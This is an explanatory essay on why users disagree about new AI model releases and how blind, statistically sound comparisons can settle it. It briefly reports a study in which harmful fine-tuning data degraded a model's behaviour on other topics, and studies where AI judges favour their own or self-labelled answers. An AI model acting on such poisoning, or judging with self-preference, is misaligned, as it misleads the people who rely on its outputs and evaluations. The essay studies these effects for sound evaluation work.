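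| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3% |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), and the others from Human Progress. Harnesses may account for part of the rise. The tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used stronger harnesses than earlier tests, so the doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 does not come from the models alone.

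The pass mark also affects how progress looks. A client's video that is nearly right still counts as a failure, so small improvements on many projects can leave the pass rate unchanged until the work becomes acceptable, when it can rise quickly. Freelancers' clients would see the same pattern if they only paid for finished work. Someone who uses a model for first drafts would see steadier progress.

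Even Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index. An Epoch employee could find either of those two disappointing without contradicting the index, which only ranks models against one another.

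## Does the disagreement survive when the model's name is hidden?

Nearly everyone who posts a verdict on a new model knows which model they are judging, and has perhaps seen the launch claims or a friend's complaint. If users disagree because of the expectations this creates, they should mostly agree once the name is hidden, and researchers should be able to start a disagreement by giving one model two names. If users disagree because they want different things from a model, hiding the name should change little.

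| Source of the disagreement | If nobody sees the names | If one model has two names |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | It shrinks | It appears |
| Different work or tastes | It stays | Little changes |
| Different settings or versions | It shrinks only if everyone gets the same service | Little changes |

A model's name can cause disagreement only if it gives users different expectations. If everyone expects GPT-5 to be brilliant and so rates it half a point too high, the average rating is wrong, but users disagree no more than before. Researchers who study labels create different expectations by giving people different descriptions. On launch day everyone sees the same name, so differences in expectations have to come from what each user has read and which models they have used before.

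### One model, two labels

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) had 365 people from the United Kingdom plan a week's holiday for two on £2,000 with a chatbot's help. Participants first chose between two models, both called GREGALE, one rated five stars out of five for performance and the other three. Both were really OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

About half of the participants also saw an energy rating like those on European fridges, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star model. The three-star model was chosen by 4.7% of participants who saw no energy rating and 39.3% of those who saw one. Klesel and Messer then compared the users of the two models within the group that saw the ratings.

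| Median | Chose five stars (105 people) | Chose three stars (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Perceived quality, from 1 to 7 | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| Number of prompts | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The differences in satisfaction and perceived quality were statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. By the paper's statistics, a randomly chosen five-star user would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen three-star user about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

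Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, meaning that what people have heard about a system changes how good it seems to them. But participants picked their own label, so part of the gap may come from differences between the people who chose each one. Those who gave up two stars to save energy may already have been less impressed by AI, and might have rated any chatbot lower.

The energy ratings offer a cleaner test because participants were randomly assigned to see them or not. About 95% of the people who didn't see them used the five-star model, compared with 61% of those who did. If having three stars instead of five lowers satisfaction by 0.67 points, average satisfaction should be about 0.23 points lower in the group that saw the ratings (0.67 × 0.346). Klesel and Messer published their data, so other researchers could check this. However, seeing an F for energy might also make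 people less happy with the five-star model, which would weaken the test.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* randomly assigned model labels in a study of 162 American workers, using three GPT and three Claude models. Each participant first read a page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described either the model they were about to use or a better or weaker one from the same company. For example, someone could read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5.

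Before they had typed a word, participants rated the model as follows.

| The page described | Usefulness and ease of use, from 1 to 5 | Intelligence, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A better model than the real one | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real model | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| A weaker model than the real one | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. Afterwards the ratings were closer together, but a gap remained. The paper's main text gives no significance test for this gap, so the label's lasting effect is less certain than its effect on first impressions.

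But any remaining gap is striking because the two groups mostly used different models. The best model in a family has no better one it could be described as, and the worst has no weaker one, so two-thirds of the people who read about a better model were using the weakest in its family, and two-thirds of those who read about a weaker model were using the best. If participants had judged only by the work, the second group should have finished with the higher ratings.

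Better models led to better work, as graded by GPT-5, but the labels had no detectable effect on its quality. The labels did change how people worked, most clearly when the task was to invent phrases. People who expected a better model sent more and shorter messages, and their final phrases stayed closer to the model's wording. Those who expected a weaker one wrote longer messages and built more on its suggestions. These differences may have been largest on this task because it had no right answer, but everyone did it last, so the differences may instead have grown over the session.

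The paper concludes that users' ratings measure expectations at least as much as the model itself. Its evidence is that how well the model met people's expectations predicted how their impressions changed, but the quality of their work did not. However, GPT-5 graded that work, and its grades correlated at only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Grades this noisy could hide a real relationship between quality and impressions. Asking whether a model met expectations is also close to asking whether it was good, as the older studies of customer satisfaction found. The experiment therefore shows that labels affect ratings, but not that they matter as much as the model does.

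### Experiments with sham AI

In some earlier experiments, the "AI" did nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) took the idea from medical trials in which some patients get a sugar pill. Participants rearranged letters into words, and some of them believed that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to suit them, although nothing was adjusting it.

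The first experiment compared three groups totalling 255 people. One group believed an AI was tracking their errors, another believed it was reading their stress through a webcam, and the third knew they had no AI. People in the error-tracking group expected to do better than those without AI, and afterwards they still rated their own performance higher. The webcam story had no clear effect. All three groups solved about 70% of the puzzles.

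In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with it and 21 without it, but they solved about 24 each time. Afterwards, they still thought they had done better with the AI.

The webcam story had a detectable effect when each person tried both versions, but not when separate groups tried one each. Comparing people with themselves makes small effects easier to detect, which may fully explain the difference. The result is still relevant to new releases, because users who switch to a new model usually compare it with one they already know.

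Lowering people's expectations of AI may be harder than raising them. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Half read that an AI system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The other half read that the system was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened performance and raised stress. No AI was involved in either case.

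Participants expected to do better with the AI on, whichever description they had read. The average of their forecasts and their later estimates was about 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They were faster and more accurate when they believed it was on, but only by 7 milliseconds and 0.7 percentage points. Only 27 of the 64 fully believed in the AI when the researchers asked them at the end.

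Kloft and colleagues then gave the negative description to 90 more people online. About half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. This half expected less from the AI than the others did, but on average they still expected it to help them overall and make them faster. If chatbot users are equally hard to discourage, a company can't lower their hopes much by promising little. That might be one reason Anthropic's modest announcement of Opus 4.8 did not clearly lead to milder verdicts.

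In other studies, the effect of a description disappeared or reversed during use. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse. They told the students in one round that AI was predicting their movements and in another that it was responding to signals from their bodies, and staged a small connection error to make the story convincing. The students expected to do better with either supposed AI than with a plain mouse. After using it, they reported no significant difference in workload or ease of use, and they were no faster or more accurate.

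With only 28 students, the researchers could have missed a small effect. People can also see at once whether they have clicked on a target, so a label has less room to influence them than when they judge a holiday plan. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kosch and colleagues' puzzles also had right answers and the effect on people's ratings lasted.

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues found the opposite effect in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). Participants worked with a chatbot that people were secretly operating, so its ability was the same under every description. Those who had read a description suggesting low competence rated it higher than those who had read one suggesting high competence. Their ratings moved away from the expectation the description set, which is called contrast. Klesel and Messer's result, if the label caused it,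 is assimilation, in which ratings move toward the expectation.

Expectations can therefore push a rating up or down, and nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen with a particular release.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 without their names

After users protested against the replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5, Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers, funded and ran a blind comparison of the two models. The 490 evaluators held 850 conversations on personal matters, such as asking for sensitive life advice or just venting. They wrote their own prompts and received answers from "Model A" and "Model B", with the labels shuffled for each conversation. Surge AI left out science and advanced reasoning, where GPT-5 was supposed to have improved most.

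Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the other 9% a tie. Surge AI describes this both as a slight preference for GPT-4o and as a "clear preference".

The second description is too strong. Leaving out the ties, evaluators chose a winner in about 774 conversations, roughly 408 for GPT-4o and 366 for GPT-5. To compare this with chance, divide the lead by the square root of the number of decided conversations:

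*z* = (408 − 366) / √774 ≈ 1.5

If every evaluator had tossed a coin, one model or the other would have led by at least this much about 13% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.13), well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. GPT-4o's true share of the decided conversations could plausibly be from 49% to 56%. That range should probably be a little wider, because some evaluators judged more than one conversation.

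The near-even split is more informative than the small lead because it shows that evaluators still disagreed when the models' names were hidden. If we picked two of these decided conversations at random, the evaluators would have preferred different models about half the time, which is the most disagreement possible between two options. The confusion over ChatGPT's router can't explain the split, because Surge AI used one fixed version of each model.

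People who saw no difference and guessed would also split evenly, though. The reasons evaluators gave suggest many did notice differences. They found excessive flattery in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's. They thought both models often sounded robotic, GPT-5 more so. They also complained that GPT-4o's answers seemed to end the conversation, while GPT-5 asked follow-up questions, but these tended to be formulaic.

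Evaluators also disagreed about whether a quality such as reassurance was good. One asked about a lack of success in dating, and GPT-4o offered reassurance such as "you're worthy of love, just as you are". The evaluator wanted practical advice and preferred GPT-5, which suggested asking trusted friends for feedback. Another evaluator found GPT-5 clear and useful but felt that it had missed the vulnerability in the prompt, while GPT-4o was like a friend who understood.

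These two people wanted different things, but they also asked different questions, so the study can't fully separate their tastes from differences in what they were working on. It also can't show how stable anyone's taste was, because evaluators averaged fewer than two conversations each. To test that, Surge AI would have had to give the same person many pairs to compare and see whether they kept choosing the same model.

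In August 2025 an anonymous developer built a public website that showed visitors pairs of answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 without naming the models. Visitors voted in 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then learned which model they had preferred. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, but many had preferred GPT-4o. Technical users tended to favour GPT-5, and people who wanted emotional support, creative collaboration or casual conversation often favoured GPT-4o.

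The article gives no vote counts, and the people who posted their results chose to do so, perhaps because the results surprised them. Many of the individual results also mean little, because someone with no preference has a 38% chance of choosing the same model in at least four of five rounds. In 20 rounds, a visitor would have to choose one model at least 15 times for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

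Each model had a small lead in one of the two tests, which is unsurprising because Surge AI's evaluators discussed only personal subjects, while the website also included technical problems. In both tests, each model had substantial support when people couldn't see the names.

People can sometimes recognize a model even when its name is hidden. GPT-4o used more emojis and a more casual tone, so a Surge AI evaluator who had followed the argument online might have guessed which answer was which. The website's developer had both models write short answers without formatting because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". But this also removed some of the warmth and expansiveness that GPT-4o's fans liked. A stricter blind test can therefore make the models seem more alike than they are in normal use.

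Neither test could address users' anger at losing GPT-4o, since an evaluator comparing two anonymous answers has lost nothing.

### AI judges and model names

Many tests use AI models to grade answers, so labels could also distort measurements that involve no human opinion. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 short blog posts that the three models had written. With no names shown, Claude picked its own post as the best 47% of the time. This rose to 60% when each post carried its real author's name, and fell to 18% when Claude's posts appeared under Gemini's name. Scores for particular qualities, such as coherence, moved by at most 12 percentage points. The posts covered only ten topics, so the exact figures may not hold for other writing.

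Some of that effect may come from the reputations of the three companies. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this by naming no model. Ten AI judges scored sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Each set was labeled as either the judge's own selection or another model's. The "own" label raised the average score by about 0.4 points, whether or not it was true.

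Two studies from November 2026 found smaller effects. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer's reliability only about 0.1 points higher out of 7 when the prompt presented it as their own, and they were no less willing to correct it when it was wrong. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions and strongly favoured their own even without names. Showing the names reduced this preference by about 8%. Hiding names is a sensible precaution when AI models do the grading, but it does not make them impartial, because they can also favour the content or style of their own answers.

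### How much disagreement a label can add

The label experiments measured how far ratings move, not how often users disagree, but a rough calculation can connect the two. The 63% figure in Klesel and Messer's experiment corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely ratings are spread). *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reported first-impression gaps of 0.43 and 0.66 standard deviations.

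Suppose people's preferences between an old and a new model follow a bell curve, and that they split evenly when the names are hidden. Two users then see the names. One has heard good things about the new model, which moves their preference a quarter of a standard deviation towards it. The other has heard bad things, which moves theirs equally far towards the old model. The first now has a 60% chance of preferring the new model and the second has a 40% chance, so they will disagree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 50% when the names are hidden.

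The table also shows what happens if the label effect is twice as large, or if the new model is clearly better.

| Without names | Disagreement without names | With a gap of half a standard deviation | With a gap of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half prefer the new model | 50% | 52% | 57% |
| 80% prefer the new model | 32% | 34% | 39% |

Label effects of this size would therefore add only a little to the disagreement that differences in work and taste produce. They could still make it more heated, for example by turning a mild preference into a claim that the new model is a disaster.

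The calculation may underestimate the effect of a model's name. Ratings vary partly because some people are more generous than others, but this matters less when one person compares two models, so the name's effect could be larger relative to the variation that remains. It could be larger still when the two models give almost identical answers, because someone who sees no difference between them may go by the name. Many users may be in this position when a new model is only slightly better than the last one.

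A direct test would have the same users judge successive releases with and without the names, but none of these experiments did this. Surge AI's evaluators never saw the names, so nobody knows whether seeing them would have changed the 48–43 split. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, each participant used only one model, and the labels often referred to models released several years apart.

In the missing study, people who use a model every day would compare two models, such as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, on their own tasks, with the names visible for a random half of the pairs and hidden for the rest. If a user prefers 4.8 when the names are visible but has no preference when they are hidden, the preference probably came from expectations. If the user prefers 4.8 either way, the preference comes from the answers, and another user who consistently prefers 4.7 has an equally real preference.

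## A test that could settle a disagreement

Suppose an editor of legal handbooks says a new model is much better than the old one, while an editor of magazine features says it is worse. To find out why they disagree, they need both models, some of their past work, and a third person or a short program to shuffle the answers. Many users would welcome such a procedure, since 83% of respondents in the survey by Itzhak and colleagues were interested in tools that would make informal tests more structured or automatic.

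The editors should change one thing at a time. If they change the tasks and settings and hide the models' names all at once, and then agree, they won't know which change ended the disagreement.

### What to write down first

Each editor writes down the result they expect as a number, such as "the new model will win 14 of 20 comparisons". They also decide how many tasks to use, what counts as a win and when to stop. Researchers call this preregistration, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as best practice. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

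Stopping a test as soon as one model seems to be ahead makes a false result more likely. Suppose the models are equally good. An editor who checks the score after every comparison, and stops once it looks statistically significant, has about an 11% chance of declaring a winner within 20 comparisons. The chance is 4% if the editor waits for all 20.

Next, they name the baseline and its settings, because "better than the old one" is too vague. They specify the exact version of each model, the application, the effort setting, any standing instructions, and whether the model has access to earlier conversations.

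Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and looked for bad behaviour on other subjects. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Two testers who chose different settings could have disagreed about whether the training had affected the model at all.

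The editors also have to choose whether to give both models the same prompts or adapt the prompts to each. Identical prompts show what happens to someone who switches models and changes nothing else, while adapted prompts show which model is better for someone willing to learn how to prompt each one. Editors who adapt prompts should practise on tasks outside the test, or the model they practised with will have an unfair advantage.

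### Choosing tasks and running both models

The tasks should come from real past work, chosen by a rule such as every fifth job from the last three months. Some should be jobs the old model failed, because the new model can at best match it on the rest.

Choosing jobs that the old model failed creates a different problem. Suppose both models complete any given job 70% of the time. An editor who gives the new model ten of the old model's failures will see about seven successes, which looks like a large improvement. But the old model would also complete about seven if it tried them again. So the editors have to run both models afresh instead of comparing new answers with remembered ones.

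They also need to save everything the model had to work with. Goedecke points out that real problems are hard to turn into tests because they depend on an enormous amount of context. A request to "fix the third paragraph" is useless as a test without the article, the house style and the earlier drafts.

The editors should alternate between the two models during the same hours, so that any trouble with the company's servers is likely to affect both. Before the full test, they can try a few published questions and compare the scores with published results. The International Network's guidance recommends a check like this because a provider can serve a model in a degraded state without the tester noticing.

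### Hiding the names and judging the answers

The third person gives each pair of answers neutral labels, tosses a coin to decide which comes first, and keeps the record of which model wrote each one. The editors then judge correctness and style separately, because a single overall verdict can't show whether an editor chose an answer because it was right or because it was pleasant to read. They judge correctness against a standard they wrote beforehand, such as whether the edited text still states the deadline for an appeal. After making both judgments, they say which answer they would rather use.

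A few of the pairs should contain two answers from the same model. Kaplan calls this a null test and uses it to measure how much difference appears when nothing has changed. If an editor confidently calls one of those answers far better, the editor's strong preferences on the other pairs deserve less weight, since they could also come from variation in a single model's answers.

An AI model could do the judging, but its verdicts are less certain than they look. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual margins of error in two applications were 53% to 70% too small because they left out the uncertainty from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions.

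### The sign test

The simplest way to analyse the results is the sign test. The editors leave out the ties and count how many of the remaining comparisons each model won. These are the decided comparisons. If an editor has no real preference, each decided comparison is like a coin toss, and the chance that the new model wins exactly *k* out of *n* is

*n*! / (*k*! · (*n* − *k*)!) × 0.5^*n*

Suppose the new model wins 8 of 10. Ten coin tosses can fall in 1,024 ways, of which 56 give eight or more heads and another 56 give eight or more tails. The two-sided *p*-value is 112/1,024, or about 0.11. A result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would come up by luck about one time in nine, so 8 to 2 is compatible with chance. For 9 to 1, the *p*-value is 22/1,024, or about 0.02, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

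An 8–2 result is compatible with a true preference for the new model anywhere from 44% to 97%, so it shows neither that the new model is better nor that the two are equal.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives the *z* formula used earlier for Surge AI's results. It suits large samples but works badly for small ones. For a result of 8 to 2, it gives a *z* of 6/√10, or 1.90, and a *p*-value of 0.06, about half the correct figure. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same kind of overconfidence in the usual margins of error for scores. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the standard formula gives 100% with a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

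### How many comparisons it takes

Testers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a preference that really exists. If the true share of wins is *p*, the number of decided comparisons they need is about

*n* = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))²

Detecting a true 60:40 preference takes about 194 decided comparisons, and detecting a 70:30 preference takes about 47. The table covers smaller and larger tests.

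| Decided comparisons | Narrowest significant result | Chance of detecting a 60:40 preference | Chance of detecting a 70:30 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 13% | 42% |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 24% | 78% |
| 200 | 115 to 85 | 79% | over 99% |

Ten comparisons will therefore usually fail to detect even a 70:30 preference, so a user who finds no clear winner after ten prompts has learned very little.

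Testing correctness takes more tasks than testing preference, because the models often both get a task right or both get it wrong. In the earlier example, with 10 gains and 5 losses in every 100 tasks, the models' results differ on only 15 tasks in 100. Testers need about 69 tasks where the results differ, so they have to run about 460 in total.

### Why both models should do the same tasks

If the new model gets one set of jobs and the old model another, the new one may do better only because its jobs were easier. Giving both models the same jobs removes this source of luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much it helps. The variance of the difference between two average scores (the square of its typical error) is

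(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B) / *n*

where *n* is the number of tasks. The covariance is positive when both models tend to find the same tasks hard, and it is zero when they do different tasks. Miller gives an example in which the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and using the same questions cuts the variance by a third.

Giving both models the same tasks cuts the variance by about half in the example with 10 gains and 5 losses. Testers who gave each model its own set would need about 900 tasks per model instead of 460. The only extra work is keeping the tasks.

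### Ten runs of one prompt are not ten tasks

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so each prompt needs several runs, but extra runs don't make up for testing too few tasks. If an editor runs one prompt ten times and the new model wins nine, the result is good evidence about that prompt but almost no evidence about the editor's other work.

Two kinds of luck affect an average score: which tasks the tester happened to choose, and how the model happened to answer them. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each, Miller's formula for the variance is

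(variance between tasks + variance between runs / *K*) / *n*

Repeating each task reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, which makes the variance between runs of the same task twice the variance between tasks. Running ten tasks six times each then gives 60 answers, but these are only as informative as running 22 or 23 tasks once. However many times the tester repeats the ten tasks, the results are never more informative than 30 tasks run once.

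Near-copies of a task cause the same problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school maths problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one selection to another. With 100 problems from 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the usual 95% margin of error contained the true score only 51% of the time. Software tasks from the same project are much less alike, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random. The magazine editor should therefore take jobs from many articles rather than thirty paragraphs from one.

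*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Testers confuse the two here. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider range. The editors want to know how the models will perform on future work, so they should combine all the runs of a task into one result and count that task once.

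How many runs they need depends on the work. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding models ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The scores of identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. One model solved 34% of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 53% at least once but only 16% every time. So two users with the same model and prompt could have seen opposite results on more than a third of the problems.

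Results can vary more on a single long job. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI models improve a program that predicts flight delays. A larger model was clearly better than a smaller one over about 150 runs of each, but with only one run each, the smaller model would have won 28% of the time. On an expense-claims task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office software, one model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third.

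Someone who only needs the job done can use this variation without ranking the models. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that rejecting any attempts that broke the rules and keeping the best of three reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. Three attempts were still far too few to show which model was better.

### Matching the result to an explanation

Suppose each editor contributes 30 jobs, and both judge all 60 pairs of answers with the models' names hidden. The table shows three patterns they might find. Each number is how many times out of 30 an editor picks the new model.

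| Explanation | Legal editor on handbooks | Magazine editor on handbooks | Legal editor on features | Magazine editor on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different work | 22 | 21 | 9 | 8 |
| Different tastes | 22 | 9 | 21 | 8 |
| Different expectations | 16 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

If the editors disagree because they do different work, both will prefer the new model for handbooks and the old one for features, and each was right about their own work. If they disagree because their tastes differ, they will disagree about the same answers for both kinds of job. Surge AI's blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 could not separate these two causes this way.

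A difference that comes from expectations fades when the names are hidden. Before accepting this explanation, the editors should judge another set of pairs with the names showing and everything else unchanged. If they disagree again, the names are probably responsible. If they still agree, the cause was something else that changed in the test, such as the effort setting or a run of bad luck, and they can look for it by restoring their original settings one by one. A result of 15 wins out of 30 wouldn't show that the models are equal, since it is compatible with a true preference anywhere from 31% to 69%.

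To check the service, the editors run the same jobs on several days, as the public trackers do, using both of their accounts. If the results change from day to day by more than chance would explain, that suggests the service is the cause. If the results differ between the accounts at the same hour, the company may be giving the two editors different versions, as happened by accident in some of Anthropic's confirmed faults.

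Chance alone can produce a large drop in a model's score. Suppose a model completes 16 of 20 jobs on Monday and only 10 on Tuesday, because it fails 8 jobs it had completed and completes 2 it had failed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time (*p* = 0.11). The editors should run the jobs again before they accuse anyone.

Dividing an unclear result into smaller groups until one looks significant also raises the risk of a false alarm. If two equally good models are compared separately on seven kinds of work, the chance that at least one comparison wrongly shows a difference is up to 30%. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, corrects for this by counting every comparison the tester made, including any the tester might prefer not to report.

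### Reading other people's reports

Most people will never run such a test, but they can look for the same details in what others post. A useful report names the task, and preferably includes the prompt and the answer, because "it's worse at coding" could refer to many different tasks. It also names the model the writer used before, since a comparison with last month's model is a different claim from a comparison with last year's. It gives the settings too, because Opus 4.8's scores of 42 and 63 on Every's coding test were only one effort level apart.

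Readers also need to know how many times the person posting a result tried the task. A screenshot of one failure proves that the model can fail, but one failure in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. A screenshot of one success has the same weakness, and it may show the best of twenty attempts. Small gains in official scores call for similar caution, because Bjarnason and colleagues warn that an improvement of two or three points may be luck when each task was run only once.

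The author's interests also matter. AI companies want their releases to look good, firms that sell evaluations benefit if people distrust benchmarks, and people with large followings gain attention from strong opinions. A report can be true despite these interests, but they are a reason to give more weight to reports that others can check than to those that rest on the author's word.

### Keeping a record of expectations

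Anyone who writes down an expectation before each release can find out over time whether they are well calibrated. Each entry needs only the date, the expected share of wins for the new model, and the result of the same kind of blind test. Here is an invented record of five releases, with 20 decided comparisons for each.

| Release | Expected wins for the new model | Actual wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
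| 1 | 75% | 60% | −15 |
| 2 | 70% | 65% | −5 |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | −20 |
| 5 | 65% | 60% | −5 |

Over five releases, the new model did an average of 7 points worse than this user expected. A result from 20 comparisons has a typical error of about 11 points, so the average of five such results has a typical error of about 5. The user has probably been a little too hopeful, but five releases are too few to be sure.

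Users can also record how confident they are and score their predictions. For example, someone might say there is a 90% chance that a new model will win more than half of the comparisons. Their Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model wins more than half and 0 if it doesn't. They would score 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A person who says 90% for every release and is right three times out of five averages 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

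The record is also useful in later arguments. If a user was disappointed by five releases in a row, but four of them won their blind tests, the user has good reason to suspect that the next disappointment will also come from hoping for too much.

### Where the test falls short

A model can sometimes be identified from its writing even when its name is hidden. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to recognise which of five chatbots from 2024 had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when the models had to answer in plain text. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. With four sizes of one Qwen model, the program was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

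That program was trained on 10,000 answers from each model, and people are probably much worse at telling which model wrote an answer. But someone who has used a model every day for a year has also seen many of its answers. The editors can check whether they recognize the models by guessing which one wrote each answer. If an editor guesses correctly in 15 of 20 pairs, the test was not really blind for that editor.

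Long jobs are expensive to repeat. Armin Ronacher's 35-hour experiment with Astra cost about $1,200, so running two models three times each on a job that size would cost about $7,200. Shorter jobs are affordable, though the price depends heavily on the harness. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that the same job cost 8 cents per run in one harness and $1.86 in another. Running two models three times each on 47 such jobs would cost about $23 in the first harness and $525 in the second.

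Finally, the old model may no longer be available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back days later only because users protested. Saved answers are a partial substitute if the user also kept the prompts and settings, and saved every answer instead of only the memorable ones. But they show only how the old model responded on those occasions. It is therefore best to prepare before a release, by running twenty or thirty ordinary jobs several times each on the current model and keeping all the answers.
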